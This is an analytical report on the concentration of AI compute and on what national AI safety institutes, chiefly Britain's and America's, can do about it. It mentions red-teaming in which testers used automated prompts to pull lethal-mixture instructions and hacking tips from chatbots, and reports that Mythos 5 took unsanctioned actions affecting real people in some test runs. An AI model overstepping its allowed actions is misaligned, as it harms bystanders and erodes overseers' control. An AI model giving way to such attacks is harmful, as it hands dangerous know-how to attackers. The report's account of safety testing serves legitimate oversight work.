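# Compute concentration and whether national AI safety institutes can address it

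## Who controls AI computing power, and what AI safety institutes are

Compute is the processing capacity, mainly specialised chips in data centres, that companies use to train and run AI models. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips wired together, and answering its users takes many more. Five companies own most of the world's compute, and five developers use a large part of it. This concentration affects prices and competition in the AI industry. It also determines which companies a government must deal with to learn what the most capable models can do.

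AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and research their risks. The first were set up in 2023, and their international network now has ten members. The institutes work closely with the companies that own or rent AI chips, but hardly any have a say in who may buy chips, the terms on which cloud companies rent them out, or which companies may merge. Whether an institute could address concentration depends on its powers and on what exactly is concentrated.

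### Ownership, use and market power

People debating compute often conflate owning chips, using them, and having market power, which is the ability to raise prices, worsen terms or shut out rivals without losing enough customers to make it unprofitable. A company can have one of these without the others. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, use enormous amounts of compute but own very little. Oracle owns a great deal and rents most of it out. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips and sells them to others, so ownership figures do not reflect its market power.

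No public register of AI chips exists. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that pieces them together from company accounts, analysts' reports and press coverage. Because chips differ in speed, Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same rated peak processing power. One of Google's seventh-generation chips can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Real performance also depends on memory and software, which this measure leaves out.

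Epoch AI found that, by this measure, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. These five are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre companies. An Epoch AI newsletter using the same dataset gives their share as about two-thirds, up from roughly 60%, so the level is uncertain by a few points, but both versions show a slow rise. Google alone held around 5 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies together held just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad.

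Outside the five, the most important owners are probably the "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in AI, of which CoreWeave is the largest. Governments own little. Investments supported by non-US governments, which Nvidia calls "sovereign AI" projects, made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI thinks companies own most of those chips. All these numbers are approximate, because Epoch AI assigns chips to whichever company seems to control them, even where outside investors hold part of the data centre, and counts most chips when the vendor books the sale, which can be months before anyone switches them on.

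The use of AI chips is distributed differently from their ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers use for research, training and inference (running a finished model for its users). The table below gives the medians and 90% intervals for December 2025. Its last two columns are calculated from the medians.

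| Developer | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of the five (%) | Share squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.45 | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.84 | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.42 | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.26 | 264 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.04 | 101 |
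| Total | 6,127,000 | | 100 | 2,219 |

The intervals for DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders cannot see how the parent companies divide their chips between the AI lab, cloud customers and other uses such as choosing which advertisements to show. OpenAI's compute is easier to estimate because the company has disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 two years earlier. OpenAI's median is the highest, but its interval overlaps so much with DeepMind's that DeepMind could easily have more compute. The list has no Chinese developers. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) attributes this mainly to the research being incomplete, though Epoch AI, which published it, also believes these five had the most compute.

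### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities put a number on concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. They square each company's percentage share of a market and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal companies score 1,000. The sum for the five developers in the table is about 2,220. *Guideline 1* of the merger guidelines that the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission issued in December 2023 treats any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated and a rise of more than 100 points as significant. *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (Quillian and Nabili, 2025) notes that the 2023 text lowered the threshold back to its pre-2010 level. The Global Legal Post reports that the second Trump administration decided to keep it.

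The score of 2,220 is weak evidence that the five developers are highly concentrated, because any index of only five companies exceeds the 1,800 threshold. Five equal shares of 20% give the lowest possible score, 2,000 (5 × 400), so only about 220 points reflect differences in size.

The table overstates concentration because it treats the five companies as if they used all the world's compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s had been sold by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. Measured against 16 million, OpenAI's share falls from 28% to 11%, and the five together account for 38%. Because the index uses squared shares, their contribution to it falls from 2,220 to about 325. Other users add to this, but even if each were as large as OpenAI, the total would stay below 1,000.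 With Epoch AI's low estimate of 12 million for working chips, that ceiling rises to about 1,240. The error ranges matter less than the choice of total. Putting DeepMind at the top of its interval and leaving the others at their medians raises the five-company index only to about 2,450.

The index is higher for ownership than for use, but still under the threshold. Google owns about 25%, Meta about 10%, and the other three hyperscalers about 36% combined. Assuming nobody else owns more than 5%, the index is between 1,150 and 1,600, depending on how those three divide their share.

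None of this shows that compute is a competitive business. Authorities calculate the index for a market, meaning the set of products a buyer can choose among, and the world's stock of AI chips is not a market in that sense. A developer that wants 300,000 linked chips next year cannot collect them from thousands of small owners and can turn to only a few companies. Other market definitions give far higher scores. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, cite an analyst's estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia had 98% of data-centre graphics processor sales. That share alone would put the index above 9,600, although the category excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

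OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15–20% of working AI compute at the end of 2025, and both were growing faster than the industry. Epoch AI supposes that their combined share starts at 20% and grows by a third each year. It would then double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. If each company held 40%, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration would be at least 3,200. Epoch AI presents this scenario as an illustration, not a forecast. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already close to $1 trillion a year, and the supply of new chips may not keep up with what the two companies want to buy.

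### Why compute concentrates

Foundation models are large general-purpose models that companies adapt to many tasks. Korinek and Vipra treat training one as a fixed cost, which the developer pays once whether the model has a thousand users or a billion. They cite an estimate of $130 million for the compute that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, and say such spending has roughly tripled each year over the long run. Serving one more user costs little by comparison, so the average cost falls as the user base grows. The same model can also write code, edit text and plan a holiday, which spreads the fixed cost over many products. If training costs rise faster than the available revenue, fewer companies can cover them, and the industry moves towards natural monopoly.

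Korinek and Vipra left open whether costs or revenues would rise faster. Both have since risen steeply, at least for the leaders. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute that year, roughly three times what it spent in 2025. This revenue has kept the leading developers in business, but they spend much of it on more chips, which smaller rivals then cannot get.

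Advance purchasing also helps explain why computing power is concentrated. New chip factories are expensive and depend on specialised techniques, so supply cannot quickly follow demand, but a company with money can reserve capacity before it exists. Korinek and Vipra count compute among the scarce assets that early leaders have taken, along with data and skilled staff. Skilled staff tend to go where the chips are because researchers want to run large experiments. In April 2026 alone, Anthropic signed multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google and added CoreWeave as a supplier. It then agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI. The rent for Colossus 1 and part of a second site could reach $15 billion a year. By May, the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen by around 30% since the start of the year, and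 Epoch AI named Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause.

Some companies are also vertically integrated, meaning they operate at several stages of supply. Google designs its own AI chips, puts them in its own data centres, rents some to outsiders and uses others to train its Gemini models. Epoch AI has shown that Google's own chips provide almost 4 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents and make it the world's largest owner of AI computing power. Integration removes the profit margins that separate companies would add at each stage, and it protects a company that has built something specialised from being exploited by its only supplier. But an integrated company can also deny its rivals an input they need.

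Contracts can have a similar effect. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI came with the exclusive right to provide OpenAI's cloud services. In 2024 Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft, which was by then building its own models, could use this right to strangle OpenAI. But by early 2026 OpenAI was also renting from Oracle and CoreWeave and had signed deals with Google and Amazon. The exclusive contract restricted OpenAI less than it had seemed likely to, although most of OpenAI's new suppliers are hyperscalers too.

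The evidence from AI models themselves points away from concentration. Korinek and Vipra counted 16 developers that had models better than the original GPT-4 by November 2024, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag the best closed ones by about four months. In an earlier version of their paper, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2024), Vipra and Korinek expected an industry with two tiers: a few rich developers at the frontier with some market power, and many others competing hard just behind them. That still seems about right. xAI's rise shows that a newcomer could reach the frontier by paying for enormous data centres, but few newcomers can afford them.

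Even fewer companies operate further up the supply chain. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names three steps that a small number of companies dominate: chip design, fabrication, and extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns onto silicon. Nvidia leads in design. TSMC of Taiwan makes the most advanced chips for nearly all the designers, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips right beside the processor, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of it. Vipra and Korinek think making this chain more competitive is extraordinarily difficult, but say regulators can at least keep it from concentrating further. Even that is hard for most governments, because they have none of these companies on their territory.

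### Does concentration help or harm oversight?

The argument that concentrated compute helps governments oversee AI comes mainly from Sastry and colleagues, a group that includes researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. Data, algorithms and finished models are hard to control because they are easy to copy and share. Chips are physical objects, so suppliers can refuse to sell or rent them, and inspectors can count them and the operations they perform. A large training run is difficult to hide because it needs thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a lot of electricity. Because so few companies make advanced chips, a government that wants to track or restrict them has few companies to monitor. Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments can use compute to see who is building what, steer resources towards useful projects and enforce rules.

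On this view, concentrated ownership means fewer inspections are needed, since visits to five companies would cover about 70% of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent their chips, so their cloud providers could supply usage figures to check against the developers' own.

Korinek and Vipra also write that developers in a close race have a reason to skimp on safety research. They consider the free release of models excellent for competition, but no longer acceptable if those models posed severe risks. In that case, they write, governments may have to give up some competition for the sake of safety.

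However, the scarcity of computing power also gives its owners leverage over rivals and governments. A company that rents out chips has leverage over its customers when it also builds models that compete with theirs. Korinek and Vipra describe the European Union's position as delicate because it has no leading developer of its own and strict rules may keep foreign companies away. Google and Anthropic both released early models later in Europe than elsewhere. A safety institute that tests models only with the developers' consent, as the UK's does, is more exposed than the EU, because losing one company's cooperation could cut off its access to a fifth of the frontier. Korinek and Vipra expect market concentration to turn into unprecedented political and social power if AI comes to do most intellectual work.

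Sastry and colleagues also take the danger seriously, including in their own proposals. A system for controlling compute gives whoever runs it a great deal of power and can leak commercial secrets. It may also be ineffective, because better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips, and some narrow but dangerous models need little compute. They recommend exempting small-scale computing and adding legal safeguards to any controls.

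Much of the disagreement depends on legal authority. The argument that concentration makes inspection easier assumes that inspectors have a legal right to inspect. A government that can demand records benefits from having only five companies to deal with, but one that has to request them has little leverage, and even less when there are fewer companies to ask. The benefit for oversight also comes mostly from the small number of chip makers and data-centre owners. More developers could rent from the same clouds and compete with each other without much reducing what inspectors can see, though the worry about developers racing would remain.

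### What AI safety institutes do

Most institutes mainly evaluate AI models. Their staff or contractors test what a model can do, such as whether it can help someone make a weapon or break into a computer system, and whether its safeguards withstand attempts to get around them. Testing done before the developer releases the model is called pre-deployment evaluation. Institutes also work on testing methods and publish guidance for others. None of this requires power over chips, but it does require access to models and some compute to run them.

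The institutes' names and emphases differ by country, and several have changed. Britain now has an AI Security Institute and the United States a Center for AI Standards and Innovation, while Canada and Singapore have kept "safety" in the title. France has the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA). An international network includes these five countries, Australia, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the European Union, but not China.

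The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). They dropped "safety" from the name and narrowed the work to the science of testing. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses the American centre, said the centre's role in the network is to advocate for American interests as well as for good measurement.

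In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AISI, summarises it. The guidance explains how to set an evaluation's aims and choose tests to match, make results from different evaluators comparable, draw out a model's best performance, and keep proper logs. It is meant for third-party evaluators and is not binding. Individual members published shorter pieces alongside it. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems rather than models alone, and Canada's about how much evaluators should disclose. INESIA wrote about what evaluators, who are small customers in the market for chips, should do when they run short of time, expertise, access or compute.

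All of this concerns measuring models. Other parts of government are responsible for chip ownership, cloud prices and mergers, if anyone is.

### Five levers

Whether a public body can affect compute concentration depends on which tools it has. The same five kinds are relevant to a safety institute, a competition authority or a ministry that buys chips.

- Information is the power to make companies disclose what they have and what they do with it. Sastry and colleagues suggest compulsory reports from cloud providers and developers on the compute that goes into training, and the United States proposed, then revoked, a rule of roughly this kind for large computing clusters. Reporting moves no chips, but without it a government has to rely on estimates like Epoch AI's.

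- Conditions on release are requirements that a developer must meet to put a model on the market. The EU's AI Act demands risk management and documentation from developers whose general-purpose models exceed a compute threshold. Korinek and Vipra point out that such duties may weigh most on small companies, so this lever can increase concentration as a side effect.

- Supply of compute means that a government pays for capacity and decides who gets it. The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which supports researchers at universities, is an example.

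- Conduct rules tell a powerful company how to treat its customers and rivals while leaving its ownership as it is. The EU's Digital Markets Act obliges "gatekeepers", the large platforms that it designates, to keep certain data from one service apart from their other services. Korinek and Vipra doubt that it can act in time on AI, because a company normally has to meet the criteria for three years before designation, and whether it can reach cloud services at all is a separate question.

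- Control of mergers and ownership is the power to block a purchase, attach conditions to it or split a company up. In 2024 the US Department of Justice investigated Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a start-up whose software gets more work out of each chip. Companies can sometimes avoid this kind of review by not buying anything. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI developer Inflection, including its co-founders, and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Competition authorities took an interest anyway, because the deal looked like a takeover in disguise.

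## The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute is the oldest government body that tests advanced AI, and British officials have helped several other countries set up their own. By August 2026 it could test almost every frontier model before release. But it cannot order a company to hand over a model, and any effect it has on compute concentration is indirect.

### Mandate and resources

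The institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not a separate public body. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched it in November 2023 by ministerial decision, without an act of Parliament. Rost (2026) compares six systems of AI governance in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* and counts this as a weakness because politicians have already changed the institute's scope and nothing would replace it if it lost their support. Keir Starmer's government planned a bill to make it an arm's-length body, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, but Parliament had not passed one by early 2026.

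The AI Security Institute's stated mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. Its website lists its technical research as monitoring AI development, evaluating risks to national security and public safety, and working on safeguards, alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend) and control (limiting the damage if it doesn't). Neither the mission nor the research list mentions market concentration. The nearest item is working with developers to ensure responsible development, which concerns how companies build models, not how many companies can afford to. A separate body, the Competition and Markets Authority, is responsible for mergers and cloud markets.

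The institute has more than 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its website mentions "substantial funding and computing resources" but gives no figure. Bloomberg calls it the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). The institute reports more than £15 million in grant funding for outside research. OpenAI planned to spend several times that on compute every day of 2026, so grants of this size cannot change who can train a frontier model. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, mentions Isambard-AI alongside the institute, but public supercomputers like it come under a separate programme.

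The UK AI Security Institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when the government renamed it, added a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office, and announced that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (Fortune, 2025). Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start, but Fortune pointed out that it had earlier looked at whether AI could manipulate public opinion or reinforce bias in public services, and had invited grant applications on those subjects. The narrower remit probably makes the institute less likely ever to study market power, which is more an economic and social risk than a security one.

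### How the institute gets a model

Getting a closed model to test takes five steps, and the developer can stop the process at the first or second.

1. The developer agrees to take part. Sandle, reporting for Reuters in August 2026, describes voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others.

2. The developer gives the institute access before release, sometimes without the usual protections. When the institute tested Claude Mythos 5, for instance, the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Testers can then see what a model is able to do, and not only what it refuses to do.

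3. The institute's staff run their tests. Some measure skills such as finding flaws in software. Others attack the safeguards. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a team that used an algorithm to bombard a chatbot with thousands of automated prompts until it gave instructions for making a lethal mixture. The same team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours.

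4. The testers send their findings to the developer, which can fix the problems and report back.

5. The developer decides whether and when to release the model.

Rost points out that the institute, lacking legal power, cannot require changes to a model or block a release it considers unsafe. If a developer refuses access, no rule obliges anyone to tell Parliament or the public. Outsiders can read about the tests that took place, but they usually learn of a refusal only if a journalist finds out.

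Because the institute depends on so few developers, it also has a reason to stay on good terms with them, though nobody has shown that this has led it to soften a published result.

Still, the voluntary system had worked well until the autumn of 2026. Developers get skilled testing from a government that sees classified intelligence on threats, and they may hope that cooperating will prevent regulation. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Sandle that he would consider regulation if circumstances changed.

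Open-weight models are easier to get than closed ones, because the institute can download them and needs the developer's help only to test them before release. Testing either kind of model shows what it can do, but not how many chips were used to train it, who owned those chips or what the developer paid to rent them.

### The dispute over access in autumn 2026

The dispute grew out of American export policy. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rare directive that led Anthropic to revoke access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Officials worried that users could get around the models' safeguards. The White House then asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners. Gold reports in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model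 release* that OpenAI agreed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement.

Anthropic later got its models back on the market, but the government stayed involved. In August CNBC reported that the administration was deciding which organisations could join two early-access programmes, Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

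In early September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, only to a set of American organisations, and did not give it to the British institute. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) notes that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. Anthropic wrote that it was working with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the institute tested OpenAI's new Astra model that same week.

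On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until US officials had reviewed them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, writes that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. A senior US official also gave a blunter reason, "because they're American companies", and told Politico that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. The British tests of Astra a few weeks earlier seem inconsistent with that policy, unless US officials had already finished reviewing the model.

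Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two days before the Politico report. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, treats these launches as the institute's second setback within a month, but the reports are clear only about Mythos 5.1. Neither company would comment on the request.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had changed its mind and that developers could again share unreleased models with the institute (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credits behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan and says the decision covered Google DeepMind as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. Narayan also credited a recent summit that King Charles hosted for ministers and technology executives.

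*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The institute's access to Anthropic's newest models was in doubt for at least five weeks, counting from the release of Mythos 5.1.

Asked whether the new arrangement would last, Narayan said he was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models. But he added that "when you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed" about how permanent any outcome is.

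### Who had the bargaining power

The White House only had to ask, because Anthropic had already lost access to foreign customers once that year under a Commerce Department order and had every reason to avoid another. Such an export order can cut a developer off from most of the world. Britain could threaten nothing comparable. If the AI Security Institute refused to test a model, the developer would lose some useful feedback and perhaps some goodwill.

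Anthropic never publicly explained its decision. It withheld Mythos 5.1 from everyone outside the United States, so it may not have singled out the institute. Either way, British testers lost access because of a decision that involved only an American company and its government.

Concentration made the White House's task easier because it had to approach only two companies. But more competition among American companies would not have protected the institute, since the same government could have approached all of them. Even Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, belongs to an American company. For Britain, the concentration of developers in one country mattered more than their number. A strong developer outside the United States would have given the institute other models to test during the dispute, but these would not have been a substitute for the ones that British companies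 and hospitals were about to use.

Britain's success in regaining access shows it had some influence. Its testers are good, American agencies work with them, and the two governments share intelligence on many other threats. None of the reports describe a British threat to restrict sales or pass a law. Diplomacy worked this time, while the Trump administration was also softening its position on safety. Two days before the Telegraph report, the administration's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents. A minister with a less receptive counterpart might have waited much longer.

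### Can open-weight models catch up?

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the AI Security Institute, measures how long defenders have before attackers can download models with today's best hacking abilities. It is also the institute's most useful evidence on competition, because the same measurement gives an idea of how quickly rivals can follow the leading developers.

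The institute takes an open-weight model, finds the closed model that performs about as well, and counts the months between their releases. It tested two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on two kinds of problem.

The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. Eighteen were suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 needed roughly one to three years of experience, 19 needed three to ten, and eight needed more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt.

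The second kind was the cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from beginning to end. One range, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| Open-weight model | Closest closed model on short tasks | Performance on The Last Ones | Cost of a 100-million-token run |
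| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | As far as Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older | $1.19 |

The institute concludes that the best open-weight models trail by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. They are also cheaper. A full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, nearly twice as much as with GLM-5.2 and about 70 times as much as with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' list prices, but the institute ran the open models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

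The range results are the weaker part of the evidence, because the institute has fewer ranges than short tasks and cannot always tell why a model got stuck. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly overstated their lag. The study covers only hacking. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the gap at four to eight months for AI models in general, but that estimate is based on other people's data.

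A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the biggest jumps in cyber capability the institute had recorded. GLM-5.2 came out two months later and matched models from before those jumps. The institute warns that its result does not predict how soon an open model will match the newer ones.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 in July, and the British and American institutes examined it together. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the most recent frontier models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it beat GLM-5.2, making it the strongest open-weight model so far. Open models were therefore improving but remained well behind the leaders on the hardest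 work.

The results are mixed evidence about compute concentration. Two Chinese companies came within about half a year of American developers that have far more compute, so a big advantage in chips has not produced a long lead in models. This pattern fits the two-tier industry that Vipra and Korinek expected.

On the other hand, catching up with the best models is easier than advancing beyond them. The Decoder suggests that distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, may help explain Kimi K3's results. A rival could also steal a model. According to Butcher, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the institute, told the Guardian that AI companies lack the security to stop a hostile country from doing so. A rival that catches up either way still depends on someone else to pay for the next advance.

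Free weights also cost money to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, so just loading the model requires the memory of about 18 H100 chips. Most businesses would have to rent those from a cloud company. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* adds that the licence requires certain businesses that sell access to the model to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot. An open-weight model may therefore move customers from OpenAI or Anthropic to Amazon or Microsoft, which leaves ownership of compute as concentrated as before.

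The institute treats the narrowing gap between closed and open-weight models as a security problem. Defenders can use a closed model's new abilities to prepare before everyone else gets them without safeguards, and a shorter gap gives them less time. If British testers lose access to a new model for five weeks, they lose between a sixth and nearly a third of that time. A competition authority, however, would welcome rivals catching up faster. The institute acknowledges that open-weight models have real benefits, including privacy, low cost and independence from a provider, and it does not propose a ban. But if a government used the institute's findings to restrict open release, it would remove some of the strongest competition that the leading developers face.

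### Inspect and the cost of testing

Inspect is the institute's free software for evaluating AI models. The tester supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to follow and a rule for marking the answers. Inspect sends the tasks to the model, can run code the model writes in an isolated environment, and logs what happened. In November 2024 the institute published Inspect Evals, a collection of dozens of ready-made tests.

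Without Inspect, a new evaluation company would have to build its own evaluation software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, including some in the United States. They think it could become the industry standard and significantly lower the cost of entering the market, provided the government keeps funding it. British firms might gain most, since they could work with the team that develops Inspect and recruit people who already know it.

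The market is large enough for this to matter. According to government figures cited by Cavanaugh and Camilleri, Britain's AI assurance industry, which checks AI systems for customers and regulators, provides 12,500 jobs and is worth more than £1 billion a year. The government thinks it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right policies. That looks optimistic, because it implies growth of up to twentyfold in about five years.

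Inspect lowers software costs, but those may not be what holds new evaluators back. Compute for a modest test is affordable. Ten full runs of The Last Ones with Opus 4.6 would cost about $850 at the prices in the open-weight study. Larger test suites need much more compute, and skilled staff are expensive. A small company also needs the developer's permission to test a closed model before its release, as the institute does, and a free tool doesn't change that. Inspect can therefore increase competition in AI testing without increasing it in AI development.

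### The International AI Safety Report

The institute also provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, in which a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio reviews the scientific evidence. Its first full edition, from January 2025, had a section on market concentration and single points of failure. The main worry there was that if banks, hospitals and other essential services all rely on a few models, one flaw could disrupt many of them at once.

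The second International AI Safety Report, from February 2026, concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Its chapter on systemic risks covers labour markets and human autonomy, and market concentration no longer has its own section. Bengio's group does not recommend policies in either edition, so even the fuller treatment in 2025 did not propose changing who owns compute. But the narrower scope means governments have lost a regular summary of the evidence on concentration from a source that many of them support.

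### Effectiveness and independence

Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the institute highly effective. Its pre-deployment tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities, according to the department's annual report, and it has attracted skilled engineers despite paying less than the private sector. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. These facts mostly measure activity, and the main evidence for the vulnerabilities comes from the ministry that runs the institute. Outsiders can rarely check what a developer changed in response. Still, getting past a leading company's safeguards in six hours is a concrete result, and the open-weight study describes its limits carefully. The institute has also made mistakes. In nine of 43 runs of one evaluation with live internet access, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

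Rost's ratings of the institute are also mixed. He judges its accountability "adequate" because it publishes reports and shares its software, but rates its ability to correct or stop a dangerous system as "failing" because every step depends on the developer's consent. These are one analyst's judgments, and his claim that the United States has withdrawn from joint testing already looks too strong, because the UK and US institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026.

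Critics who doubt the institute's independence worry about both governments and companies. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) links the change of name to Britain's alignment with American priorities, noting that both countries had just refused to sign a joint statement on AI in Paris. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* objects to a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, which it sees as a turn towards military uses of AI. The concern about political control is reasonable, because the institute is a directorate and has little protection from its own ministers. In the autumn dispute, though, the British government defended the institute's access against American pressure.

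The government's dealings with AI companies are harder to dismiss. On the day it renamed the institute, it also announced that it would work with Anthropic on using AI in public services and scientific research, and said it wanted similar partnerships with other leading developers. The ministry that oversees the testing of Anthropic's models therefore also has an interest in the company's goodwill as a supplier. Giving the institute a separate legal status would partly separate the two roles. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a more modest protection, giving the institute work that does not depend on early access to models. For example, it could help set the standards that British evaluation companies must meet, or study how to verify that countries are keeping to agreements on AI. Both would take up the time of its technical staff, whom Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider its most important asset.

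## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US body that tests advanced AI, is in the same country as most of the leading developers, so no foreign government can easily cut off its access to models. In 2026 the US government also took far more control over new models than Britain has ever had, but the White House, the Treasury and an export-control bureau made those decisions. CAISI ran tests and had little influence on what followed. It also has no power over who owns or rents compute.

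### Three names in three years

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI created the body as the US AI Safety Institute, and also led to the rule on reporting large computing clusters. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CIO Dive reports that he accused earlier officials of using national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". His department did not immediately explain how the new body would differ. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the centre was expected to switch from safety to speeding up AI, but kept testing models.

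The center received its third name in autumn 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) refers to it as the "recently renamed" Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

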